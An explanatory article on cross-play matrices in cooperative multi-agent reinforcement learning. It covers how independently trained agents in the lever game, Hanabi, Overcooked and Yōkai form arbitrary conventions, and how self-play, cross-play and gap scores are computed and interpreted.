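# Cross-play matrices as a measure of arbitrary conventions between independently trained agents

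## Self-play, conventions and the idea of cross-play

A cross-play matrix is a table of scores from a cooperative game. Researchers train several teams of artificial agents separately, then pair every agent with partners from its own team and from the others. The diagonal cells hold the scores of agents playing with the partners they trained with, and the average of these scores is the self-play score. The remaining cells hold the scores of agents that did not train together, and their average is the cross-play score. Researchers usually take a large gap between the two averages as evidence that each team has settled on private rules of play that an outsider has no way of knowing. Many researchers also use the cross-play score as an inexpensive substitute for a trial with human partners.

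The method comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the games considered here, all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains by misleading a partner, and in most of them each player sees only part of the situation. Such a game is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every player receives an observation of the game's state and chooses an action based on its history, which is everything that player has seen and done so far. The team then collects one shared reward. A player's policy gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and the policies of all the players together form a joint policy.

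### Training with oneself

Self-play is the standard way to find a good joint policy. One learning process controls every player, plays the game many times against or alongside itself, and adjusts the policies to raise the expected score. For two players with policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, self-play searches for the pair that maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the expected total reward when those two play together. The objective includes no other partners. A training run is one complete training from one random seed (the number that fixes the initial settings and the chance events of learning), and it produces one joint policy.

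That omission does little harm in chess, Go or two-player poker. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by departing alone. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) explains that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can take its policy from any equilibrium and lose nothing when the opponent's policy comes from a different one. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Traffic flows equally well whether everybody drives on the left or everybody drives on the right, but a driver of each kind on the same road will crash. Two simulated drivers that learn together will agree on a side, but which side they choose is a matter of chance.

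An arbitrary convention is a rule that works only because both partners follow it, where another rule would have served equally well. Once training has found such a rule, it tends to persist, because an agent that abandons it alone immediately does worse. Bard and colleagues add that in games where players signal to each other, a signal's meaning depends on which other situations call for the same signal. A learner that tries changing a single action will therefore usually misjudge the value of changing the whole code.

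### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) isolates the problem in a very simple game. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without knowing which the other will pull. The team gets 1 point if both pull the same lever and nothing otherwise.

Self-play solves this easily. A lever's expected payoff is the probability that the partner pulls it. At the start both agents pull roughly at random, so each lever is worth about 0.1, but by chance some lever will be slightly ahead. Each agent gains by pulling that lever more often, which makes it a better choice for the partner too, so the lead grows until both agents pull the same lever every time and score 1.

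A second run of the same process with a different seed may end on any of the ten levers. When an agent from one run is paired with an agent from the other, they match with probability 1/10, so the average score between independent runs is 0.1. About nine in ten pairings score 0 and the rest score a perfect 1. Better training cannot raise this average, because the levers have no labels and nothing else distinguishes one from another.

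Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. This changes self-play very little. At the start of training, the odd lever has an expected reward of 0.09, against 0.1 for each of the others, and a process that maximises the team's own score ends on one of the nine. Independent runs then match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average. But the odd lever is now the only one that a stranger can pick out from the description of the game alone. Two strangers who both choose it for that reason score 0.9.

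| Game | What each run learns | Self-play score | Average cross-play score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levers pay 1 | one of the ten, by chance | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nine pay 1, one pays 0.9 | one of the nine, by chance | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Nine pay 1, one pays 0.9 | the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Choosing the 0.9 lever instead of a 1.0 lever lowers an agent's score by 0.1 with its training partner but raises it by nearly 0.8 with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues ran the second version with 30 seeds, using both ordinary self-play and their own method, Other-Play, which shuffles the labels of each agent's partners during training. Self-play agents scored 1.0 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever in training and scored 0.9 with agents from other runs as well.

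People choosing among ten real levers might score above 0.1, say by both picking the one on the far left. Hu and colleagues exclude this by design, so agents in the lever game share only the rules. They contrast this setting with Thomas Schelling's puzzle, in which two friends who lose each other in New York City must guess where to meet. People can solve that puzzle because their shared background makes some places stand out. Human players bring such a background to any game, which is a reason to expect that scores among agents might differ from scores with people.

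### Symmetry and symmetry-breaking

What makes the equal levers interchangeable is a symmetry: a relabelling of the game's states, observations and actions that leaves the game itself unchanged. Hu and colleagues write such a relabelling as $\phi$ and require three equalities to hold for every state $s$, next state $s'$, action $a$, observation $o$ and player $i$:

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

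$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s)$$

$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a), i) = O(o \mid s, a, i)$$

A relabelling qualifies if the relabelled game has the same transition probabilities, rewards and observations under the new names. Every reordering of ten equal levers qualifies, but if one lever's reward is changed to 0.9, only reorderings of the other nine do.

A symmetry can also be applied to a policy. Suppose both agents in a team always pull lever 3, and $\phi$ swaps levers 3 and 7. Applying $\phi$ to both agents' policies makes them both pull lever 7, which still scores 1, but applying it to only one agent's policy gives a score of 0. The original and relabelled teams get the same self-play score, so separate training runs can learn either one.

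Symmetry-breaking means treating options differently even though a symmetry makes them interchangeable. Partners who train together can break a symmetry in the same way and benefit from it, but partners who train apart can do so only by luck. Some arbitrary conventions, including some in the card game Hanabi, don't involve a symmetry.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yōkai

Researchers have studied these questions most in the card game Hanabi. Two to five players hold cards that everyone except the holder can see. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for each card it places, so the maximum score is 25.

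On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in a partner's hand that matches it, for example "your first and third cards are red". A hint uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If the card is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

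The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or one round after somebody draws the last card. Researchers score lost games differently. Bard and colleagues give them 0, as the published rules do, while Hu and colleagues, in their games with people, let the team keep the points it had. Bard and colleagues expect the choice to matter little in self-play, where partners do not misread each other, but found that it made a considerable difference between agents that had not trained together. The scoring rule is therefore the first thing to check when comparing cross-play scores from two papers.

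By Bard and colleagues' count, a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Strong teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. People do this from their first game. Beginners hint at a card that is ready to play, and the partner plays it on partial information, reasoning that there would otherwise be little point in mentioning it. A newcomer can work out this habit from the aim of the game.

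Self-play agents also find codes that nobody could work out. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted one particular colour to make its partner discard the first card in hand. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Unless that card is playable, the team loses a life, and losing three ends the game. The code is arbitrary, as in the lever game, because the five colours are interchangeable and the agents could have used any other colour to send the same message.

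Other conventions in Hanabi differ by more than a change of labels. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes training one agent that almost always points out a playable card by its rank and another that favours its colour. Either habit can work for a team, but no symmetry of the game turns one into the other. Swapping two colours leaves the game unchanged, but a rank cannot be swapped with a colour, or even with another rank, because a 1 must be played before a 2.

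Overcooked is one of two other games that recur in this research. Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Cooks in a small grid kitchen carry ingredients to pots and deliver soup for a shared reward. In the version in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), a soup takes three onions and 20 time steps. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

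*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turns the card game Yōkai into a test for agents. Players sort face-down cards into connected groups of one colour. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and then reveals or places a hint card, which may be ambiguous or even misleading. Players can stop the game early for a much higher score, but they forfeit that score if the groups are wrong.

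### Zero-shot coordination and the case for cross-play

Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule several firms should all use if their self-driving cars will meet on the road in situations nobody has foreseen, and the firms cannot coordinate the cars' strategies beforehand. Zero-shot coordination is the task of designing a training algorithm whose independently trained agents play well together at first meeting. It evaluates the algorithm by how well agents from separate runs play together, regardless of how well any agent plays with its own partner.

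Ad hoc teamwork is an older, similar problem in which an agent must join whatever team it finds. Researchers usually expect the agent to learn its teammates' habits as it plays. In zero-shot coordination, the agent has no earlier games from which to learn about its partner, but it may assume that the partner was also trained to play with strangers. Cui and colleagues defend this narrower problem by arguing that, in Hanabi, few of the policies that excel in self-play are ones a stranger could coordinate with at all. An agent that tried to suit all of them would be trying to match arbitrary codes like the one above. They regard zero-shot coordination as a step towards play with people.

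Researchers were concerned from the start with how agents would play with people. Carroll and colleagues had already found that self-play agents in Overcooked did very well with themselves and much worse with a model of human play. The same pattern appeared, less strongly, with real users. But human trials are slow and awkward to run. Bard and colleagues note that players are hard to recruit and get tired before there is enough data, and that online players tend to abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

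Hu and colleagues therefore proposed cross-play, a test without human participants. They trained agents several times with the same method and paired agents from different runs. They argued that if these agents fail to coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents trained by a different method, "let alone humans". The argument is persuasive because runs of one method can share the algorithm, network design and reward and differ only in the random seed, while a person shares only the rules of the game with the agents.

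Failure in cross-play supports stronger conclusions than success does. Hu and colleagues call high cross-play a necessary condition for good play with people, which leaves open whether it is even close to sufficient. An early result from Bard and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it is. They trained Hanabi agents with two learning methods. Runs of the first, an actor-critic method, reached similar scores but gave colour hints quite different meanings. The runs they inspected of the second, Rainbow, all relied on rank hints, typically to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Agents that share a habit can be expected to play well together, but their success would reveal little about how they would play with a partner who lacks it.

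Two agents with no conflicting conventions may also do badly together because one leads the other into situations that never came up in its training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the original Overcooked to this cause.

Both worries have become more pressing as methods improve. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that in two-player Hanabi the best method now scores 24.47 in cross-play and 24.48 in self-play, which leaves almost no gap to measure. In a small version of Yōkai, with nine cards and help in remembering them, Other-Play agents scored 6.6 with their own partners and 4.8 with agents from other runs, and the method that leads in Hanabi scored below 4.8 in cross-play. The value of a cross-play matrix therefore depends on whether the gap shows that agents have learned arbitrary conventions or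 whether something else can produce or hide it, and on whether a method's cross-play score predicts how well its agents will play with people.

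## Building a cross-play matrix and computing the gap

A cross-play test needs fully trained agents from several training runs and enough games to estimate how well each pair plays. The steps below are for a two-player game.

1. Train $S$ runs of the algorithm, each from a different random seed. Run $i$ produces a joint policy $\pi_i = (\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2)$, with one policy for each seat.
2. Fix the policies. Learning stops, and nothing that happens in one game carries over to the next.
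3. Seat the first player of run $i$ with the second player of run $j$ and let them play $N$ games. Do this for every ordered pair of runs, including each run with itself.
4. Enter the average score in row $i$, column $j$ of the matrix.
5. Average the diagonal cells to get the self-play score, and all the other cells to get the cross-play score. The gap is the first average minus the second.

The procedure works for any task with a score. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) applies it to simulated drivers from five runs, testing all 25 pairings and scoring them on success rate and driving realism. Cross-play scores were close to self-play scores.

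Fixing the policies also means deciding which agents to test. If researchers try many training settings and report the one with the best cross-play score, that score will tend to be inflated by luck. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in Hanabi by choosing a setting based on its cross-play score, then training new runs with that setting for the final result.

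### The formulas

Write $M_{ij} = J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$ for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, where $J$ is again the expected total reward. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the definitions in standard use:

$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} M_{ii} \qquad \mathrm{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij} \qquad \text{gap} = \mathrm{SP} - \mathrm{XP}$$

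The two cells for a pair of runs, $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$, can differ. In Hanabi the first player moves first, and an agent may be better at giving hints than at reading them. The cross-play score of a single pair is therefore the average over both seat orders:

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_{ij} + M_{ji}\right)$$

Averaging over all off-diagonal cells includes each pair in both orders. Playing only the cells above the diagonal saves half the work, but each pair then plays in only one order, so any seat advantage stays in the result.

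The cross-play average must exclude the diagonal. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) treats a training algorithm as a random source of policies, and cross-play as the expected score of two policies drawn from it independently. A diagonal cell pairs a single draw with itself, so it doesn't measure how well two independent draws score together.

### A game worked by hand

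Forkel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of a single round. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time and receive a shared payoff:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If both agents choose action 1, or both choose action 2, they get 2. If one chooses action 1 and the other action 2, they lose 2. Action 3 is safe because it gives 1 whatever the partner does. Swapping actions 1 and 2 leaves the game unchanged, so the rules favour neither.

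Suppose that four training runs end with runs A and B always choosing action 1, run C always choosing action 2 and run D always choosing action 3. The cross-play matrix is then:

| First player | A (action 1) | B (action 1) | C (action 2) | D (action 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (action 1) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B (action 1) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| C (action 2) | −2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| D (action 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

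The diagonal adds up to 7, so the self-play score is 7/4 = 1.75. The cells above the diagonal are 2, −2, 1, −2, 1 and 1, which add up to 1. The cells below it mirror them, so the twelve off-diagonal cells add up to 2, and the cross-play score is 2/12, or about 0.17. The gap is about 1.58. Including the diagonal in the cross-play average would give 9/16, or about 0.56, which is more than three times the correct value.

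The rows show differences between agents that the averages hide. With partners from other runs, A and B average 0.33, C averages −1 and D averages 1. C plays exactly as well as A, and has the lowest average only because two of the other runs happened to choose action 1. An agent's cross-play average therefore depends on which other agents are in the pool.

If every run in a pool chooses action 3, self-play and cross-play are both 1 and the gap is 0. In a large pool where half the runs choose action 1 and half choose action 2, self-play is 2, cross-play is 0 and the gap is 2. The second pool has higher self-play but lower cross-play, and a reader needs at least two of the three numbers to see this.

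### More than two players

With $n$ players, the matrix becomes an array of $S^n$ cells, one for each way of assigning runs to the $n$ seats. The $S$ cells in which every player comes from the same run give the self-play score. The other cells differ in how many of the players trained together. For example, ten runs of a three-player game make 1,000 cells, of which 10 are self-play, 720 combine players from three different runs, and 270 combine two players from one run with one player from another.

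Researchers differ on which of these to count. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, average over all $S^n - S$ cells off the diagonal, and suggest drawing a sample of them when $n$ is large. Forkel and colleagues count only the cells in which all the runs differ:

$$\mathrm{XP} = \frac{(S-n)!}{S!}\sum_{j_1, \dots, j_n \text{ all different}} J(\pi_{j_1}^1, \dots, \pi_{j_n}^n)$$

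For two players this reduces to the formula above. For three, the gap depends on which teams are included in the average. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that, in three-player Hanabi, agents from three different runs had more trouble coordinating than teams with two copies of one agent and one of another. It uses the harder test, with three different runs, to compare runs of the same method. On that test, Other-Play agents from ten runs scored 17.36, compared with 23.98 with their own partners. Including teams with two copies of one agent would probably have made the gap look smaller.

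Each independently trained agent added to a team creates another chance for a misunderstanding. With one ordinary training method, Forkel and colleagues measured cross-play scores of 15.45 in two-player Hanabi, 3.57 with three players and 0.31 with four, while self-play stayed above 24 throughout. A low score in a larger team is also hard to attribute to one agent. Bard and colleagues point out that a team with more than one outside player may fail because the outside players are incompatible with each other. The average over teams whose members were all trained independently is still a fair measure of an algorithm, but one agent's average is a weaker guide to that agent than it would be in a two-player game.

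### How many games per pair

The number of games played per cell varies widely across published tests. Lanctot and colleagues used 100, *Off-Belief Learning* and Forkel and colleagues each used 5,000, and Hu and colleagues used 10,000.

Hanabi scores run from 0 to 25, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 12.5. The standard error of a cell's average is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so it is at most 1.25 points after 100 games and 0.125 after 10,000. A hundred games may be enough to spot a pair that cannot cooperate at all, but not to separate two good methods.

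Playing more games takes little time compared with training. A matrix of 12 runs with 10,000 games per cell requires 1.44 million games. Forkel and colleagues report that their code plays 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second. At that speed, the whole matrix would take a little over a minute, while training a single one of their two-player agents took more than 40 hours, so there is rarely a good reason to limit the number of games. But extra games only make the existing cells more precise, and can't reveal a convention that none of the existing runs has learned.

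### Sampled or greedy play

The matrix can change completely depending on whether the tester lets trained agents sample their moves from their policies' probabilities, as they did in training, or has them play greedily, always taking the most probable action.

In two new runs of the three-action game, the players from one run choose actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the players from the other choose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

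| How the agents choose | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Greedy | 2 | −2 | 4 |

When the agents sample, at least one of them chooses the safe action 36% of the time, and the rest of the time matches and mismatches nearly cancel out, so the two runs look almost compatible. Under greedy play, each agent always takes the action it mildly prefers, and these choices conflict. Both matrices are correct, since the sampled one describes agents that play at random much of the time and the greedy one shows which action each agent prefers.

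Forkel and colleagues studied this choice because they trained their agents with an entropy bonus, which many algorithms use to reward spread-out action probabilities so that the agent keeps trying different actions. In the three-action game, they trained five runs at each of six bonus sizes, from 0.4 to 1.4, and built the matrix from greedy play. Once the bonus passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, the agents stopped breaking the symmetry and the runs were fully compatible.

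The same team then varied the bonus in Hanabi, Overcooked and Yōkai and measured self-play and cross-play scores with both sampled and greedy actions. As the bonus grew, the gap between self-play and cross-play narrowed for both sampled and greedy actions. But both sampled scores eventually fell, because the agents more often took actions they had learned were poor. With a large bonus, greedy scores were much higher than sampled ones in Hanabi and Overcooked, but not in Yōkai. Researchers who report only sampled scores might therefore dismiss agents that coordinate very well when they act greedily.

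The tester should use either greedy or sampled actions throughout the matrix, since the gap between a greedy diagonal and sampled off-diagonal cells would be meaningless. If the agents will be used outside the test, it makes sense to test them with the method they will use there. The games take little compute, so it is easy to report results for both methods.

### A minimum self-play score

Agents that have learned nothing show no gap, so the gap alone can favor worse agents. Hu and colleagues saw this in a training scheme they tried and abandoned, in which each new Hanabi agent learns to play with a pool of its predecessors, starting from one that moves at random. The first trained agents could hardly play, scoring 1.04 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play. By the fifth round, self-play had risen to 7.22 and cross-play only to 2.04, so the gap had widened even though both scores had improved.

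Some researchers therefore set a minimum self-play score for inclusion. Wolski and colleagues compared differently coded versions of Other-Play in Yōkai and kept only those that averaged at least 5 in self-play. The rule is reasonable because two incompetent agents fail together for reasons unrelated to conventions.

But the threshold can also remove the wrong agents. In the four-run example, a threshold of 1.5 would exclude run D, the only one that plays safely with everybody. Self-play would rise from 1.75 to 2, cross-play would drop from 0.17 to −0.67, and the gap would grow from 1.58 to 2.67. Agents that avoid arbitrary conventions often score lower in self-play, as in the lever game, so the threshold should be low enough to exclude only agents that have failed to learn the game. Researchers should set it before seeing the cross-play scores and report how many runs it removed.

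### Raw gap or proportional gap

A gap of 2 points means one thing in a game with a maximum of 25 and another in a game with a maximum of 3. Dividing by the self-play score is the obvious correction, and it is older than the term "cross-play". Lanctot and colleagues built what they called joint policy correlation matrices three years before Hu and colleagues built theirs. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the seed, and filled the matrix in the way described above, with each cell holding the two players' rewards added together. From the mean of the diagonal, $\bar{D}$, and the mean of the other cells, $\bar{O}$, they computed the average proportional loss:

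$$R_{-} = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

The agents moved around small grid worlds and saw only what was near them. In Laser Tag, a player scores by hitting the other player twice with a beam of light. In Gathering, the players collect apples, and in Pathfind, both players get a point once each has reached its destination. Each player learned independently, treating the other as part of the environment.

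| Game | Own partner | Partner from another run | Raw loss | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 10.41 | 0.342 |
| Laser Tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 14.44 | 0.717 |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.41 | 0.022 |

On the smallest Laser Tag map, agents lost about a third of their reward when paired with an agent from another run, although both had trained under identical conditions. The loss grew on larger maps, where the agents saw less of the situation. Lanctot and colleagues presume that Gathering and Pathfind showed almost no loss because those games need little coordination. They then trained agents against a mixture of earlier policies, which cut the loss to 5.5% on the smallest Laser Tag map and 15.0% on the largest.

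These figures are early evidence that separate training produces incompatible agents, but weaker evidence of arbitrary conventions. Laser Tag is partly competitive, since only the player who makes the hit scores. Lanctot and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to the other player's policy, which can happen without a shared convention.

The proportional loss makes the two Laser Tag maps easier to compare. The raw loss grew by about 40% from the smallest map to the largest, while the share of reward lost doubled. But a proportion only makes sense if a score of zero means the same thing in each game. In the four-run example, the proportional loss is 1.58/1.75, or 0.90. Adding 2 points to every payoff doesn't change how anyone should play or the gap of 1.58, but it lowers the proportional loss to 0.42.

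Ratios for single pairs need even more care. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides the sum of a pair's two cross-play scores by the sum of their two self-play scores, and uses this ratio to group agents that play alike. Because cross-play scores are sometimes higher than self-play scores, the method clips the ratio to the range from 0 to 1. When all the scores are 0, the ratio is undefined, and the method sets it to 1 on the grounds that both agents have failed at the task. That may be adequate for grouping agents, but as a measure of coordination it would give the maximum value to a pair that never scores. Clipping would also hide some of the worst results. Runs A and C in the example have a ratio of −1, which would become 0, the same as for a pair that scores 0 in cross-play but does well in self-play.

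Reporting the raw gap beside the self-play and cross-play scores avoids these problems, and readers can calculate a proportion themselves if the game's scale allows it.

### The 2020 Hanabi matrices

In 2020 Hu and colleagues used cross-play matrices to compare four training methods for Hanabi. The first was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest learning method for the game. The other three added Other-Play (OP), an auxiliary task (AUX), or both to SAD. In AUX, the agent also learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each method, using four network designs with three seeds each, and averaged 10,000 games for each cell.

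| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap divided by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 | 0.89 |
| SAD + OP | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 | 0.36 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 | 0.27 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 | 0.08 |

The four methods' self-play scores lie within 0.16 points of each other, so they were practically equal by the usual measure of the time, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points. Plain SAD agents played close to perfectly with their own partners but could barely play with SAD agents from other training runs. The table showed that self-play scores can miss large differences in how well agents play with unfamiliar partners. It is now mainly of historical interest, because later methods have nearly closed the gap in two-player Hanabi.

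The auxiliary task raised cross-play more than Other-Play did, although it does not use the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on the literal meaning of hints about their cards. If so, much of SAD's gap could be removed without dealing with colour symmetry directly.

In the full matrix for SAD + OP, scores also vary widely around the average of 15.32. The models with the simplest network played almost perfectly with each other, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. The agent that scored lowest when paired with the best SAD + OP agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card in hand. Other-Play cannot rule out such a code, because the code treats all five colours alike.

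## Choosing what differs between the paired agents

Plain SAD agents averaged 2.52 with partners from other runs in Hu and colleagues' 2020 matrix, but later tests of the same method gave 4.5 and 14.12. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, got 4.5 by combining Hu and colleagues' 12 agents with 13 from SAD's original release. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, got 14.12 from ten agents they trained with different random seeds, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents also differed in network design. None of the three scores is a mistake, because a cross-play score depends on both the method and the pool of partners, and these pools were different.

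To measure how much the partner matters, Yu and colleagues also trained ten agents with each of three self-play methods and had all 30 play with one another, with 10,000 games for each of the 900 ordered pairings. For each pairing, they counted how often the agent's training partner would have made the same move as the new partner in the situations the new partner met. This rate of agreement correlated with the score at 0.874 to 0.905, depending on the method. The 900 pairings include each agent with itself, where agreement is complete and scores are high, which probably raises the correlation a little. Even so, an agent mostly plays well with new partners to the extent that they act like its training partner.

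A tester who chooses the pool therefore goes a long way towards fixing the score. The main choices, from narrow to wide, are these:

| What differs | What the agents still share | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Algorithm, code, network and settings | Does chance in training produce incompatible agents? |
| Network design | Algorithm and settings | Can teams that agree on an algorithm choose their own networks? |
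| Hyperparameters (training settings) | Algorithm and network | How closely must teams agree on the settings? |
| Implementation | The named algorithm | Is a written description of the algorithm enough, without shared code? |
| Algorithm | The rules of the game | Can an agent play with partners whose makers agreed on nothing? |

Agents that differ in one of the lower rows also have different seeds, so a low score in a wide test needs to be compared with the score from a narrower one. If agents from two implementations play badly together, the tester can attribute this to the code only after checking that agents from different runs of the same implementation play well together, for each of the two implementations.

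### Networks and training settings

Forkel and colleagues paired agents trained with entropy bonuses of different sizes. They used independent PPO (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps. They trained four runs of two-player Hanabi at each of ten bonus sizes from 0.01 to 0.10, then paired all 40 greedy agents with one another.

A table of 1,600 cells is hard to read, so they averaged it in blocks of four rows by four columns. The resulting matrix has one row and one column for each of the ten bonus sizes. For the narrow test, each block on the diagonal contains runs with the same bonus, and the average of its 12 off-diagonal cells is the ordinary cross-play score for that setting. For the wider test, each of the other blocks averages the 16 cells that pair runs from one setting with runs from another.

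Agents trained with different bonuses were almost perfectly compatible when both bonuses were large and close in size, so two teams working in that range would not need to agree on the exact number. Forkel and colleagues built separate matrices for agents with memory of earlier turns (LSTM networks) and agents that see only their latest observation (feedforward networks). The feedforward agents needed a much larger bonus to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that agents without memory struggle to work out what a partner means, and so fall back on very specialised conventions. Each matrix contains only one kind of network, so the experiment did not measure how well an agent with memory would play with one that has none.

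Another setting had a large effect even when all the paired runs shared it. IPPO estimates how good a move was partly from the rewards that followed and partly from its own prediction of future rewards. A number called $\lambda$ sets the balance, with low values relying more on the prediction. Forkel and colleagues trained four Hanabi runs at each of several values. With an entropy bonus of 0.05, the results were:

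| $\lambda$ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.80 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.90 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1.00 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

A designer who tuned $\lambda$ on self-play would see almost no difference between 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, although the cross-play scores range from 8 to 24. The two lowest cross-play averages are uncertain, with standard errors of 9.6 and 7.4 points, but the drop is too large to ignore. Forkel and colleagues think an inaccurate prediction can favour one of two equivalent actions and so make the agent break a symmetry. Two firms that agreed to use IPPO but did not specify $\lambda$ could therefore end up with incompatible agents, even if both happened to choose the same value.

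### Different code for the same algorithm

A published algorithm leaves many details to the programmer. Separate firms can build compatible agents from the description alone only if those details don't matter much. Testing this properly would require several teams to write the same algorithm from scratch, which is expensive. Researchers usually train one implementation with several seeds and assume that other people's code would give similar results.

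Wolski and colleagues tested this assumption in August 2026. Suppose there are $K$ implementations with $S$ runs each, and write $\pi_{k,i}$ for run $i$ of implementation $k$. The cross-implementation score for two different implementations $k$ and $m$ is

$$\mathrm{XIXP}(k, m) = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{XP}(\pi_{k,i}, \pi_{m,j})$$

This average includes every pair of runs, because no run belongs to both implementations. Averaging the result over all pairs of different implementations gives the overall cross-implementation score. For comparison, Wolski and colleagues computed the ordinary cross-play score within each implementation and averaged the scores. If the average within implementations is higher than the average across them, differences in the code cause a loss beyond the loss from different seeds.

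The algorithm was Other-Play, built on IPPO, and the game was the small version of Yōkai. Wolski and colleagues began with three network types, two with memory (GRU and LSTM) and one without (feedforward), and two sizes of entropy bonus. They then varied details that earlier research had found to affect PPO:

- the value of $\lambda$ and the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count;
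- whether the learning rate falls during training;
- limits on the size of each update, both to the network and to its predictions of reward;
- how the network's weights start out, and how many hidden layers it has;
- the number of batches into which the learner divides its data.

This gave 22 implementations, with eight runs each, or 176 joint policies. A single run took up to nine hours on one graphics processor. Eleven implementations averaged less than 5 points in self-play, and Wolski and colleagues discarded them. The other eleven scored as follows:

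| Pairing | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different runs, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The averages differ by 0.04 points. Wolski and colleagues conclude that, for Other-Play, the usual test with different seeds is a reasonable substitute for the more demanding one. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.25 to 0.33. The experiment therefore rules out a large extra loss, but not a loss of several per cent.

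The result is compatible with Forkel and colleagues' finding that a setting such as $\lambda$ can ruin cross-play. A detail that makes an implementation's runs incompatible with each other lowers the average within implementations as well as across them, so the comparison only detects the additional harm of mixing code.

That additional harm is hard to detect when runs of the same implementation already disagree. In the game with ten equal levers, suppose two programmers write self-play in completely different ways. Agents from separate runs match with probability 1/10, whether their code comes from the same programmer or different ones. Each run settles on a lever at random, so different code can hardly lower the match rate further. Other-Play in Yōkai may partly have this problem, since changing only the seed already lowered its agents' scores by almost two points in Ruhdorfer and colleagues'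 tests. A method whose runs agree almost perfectly, such as IPPO with a large entropy bonus in Hanabi, would be a more demanding test because any harm from the code would be easier to see.

Discarding half the implementations also narrows what the result applies to. All the feedforward versions were discarded, so the final comparison contains only networks with memory, and the discarded versions may have been the ones that differed most from the rest. There is a good argument for leaving them out, since a firm would notice that its agents played badly with each other and fix the code before release. But the finding then applies only to implementations that somebody has already checked and kept. It does not mean that anyone who follows the description of Other-Play will get an agent that works with everyone else's, because half of these attempts did not produce a competent agent.

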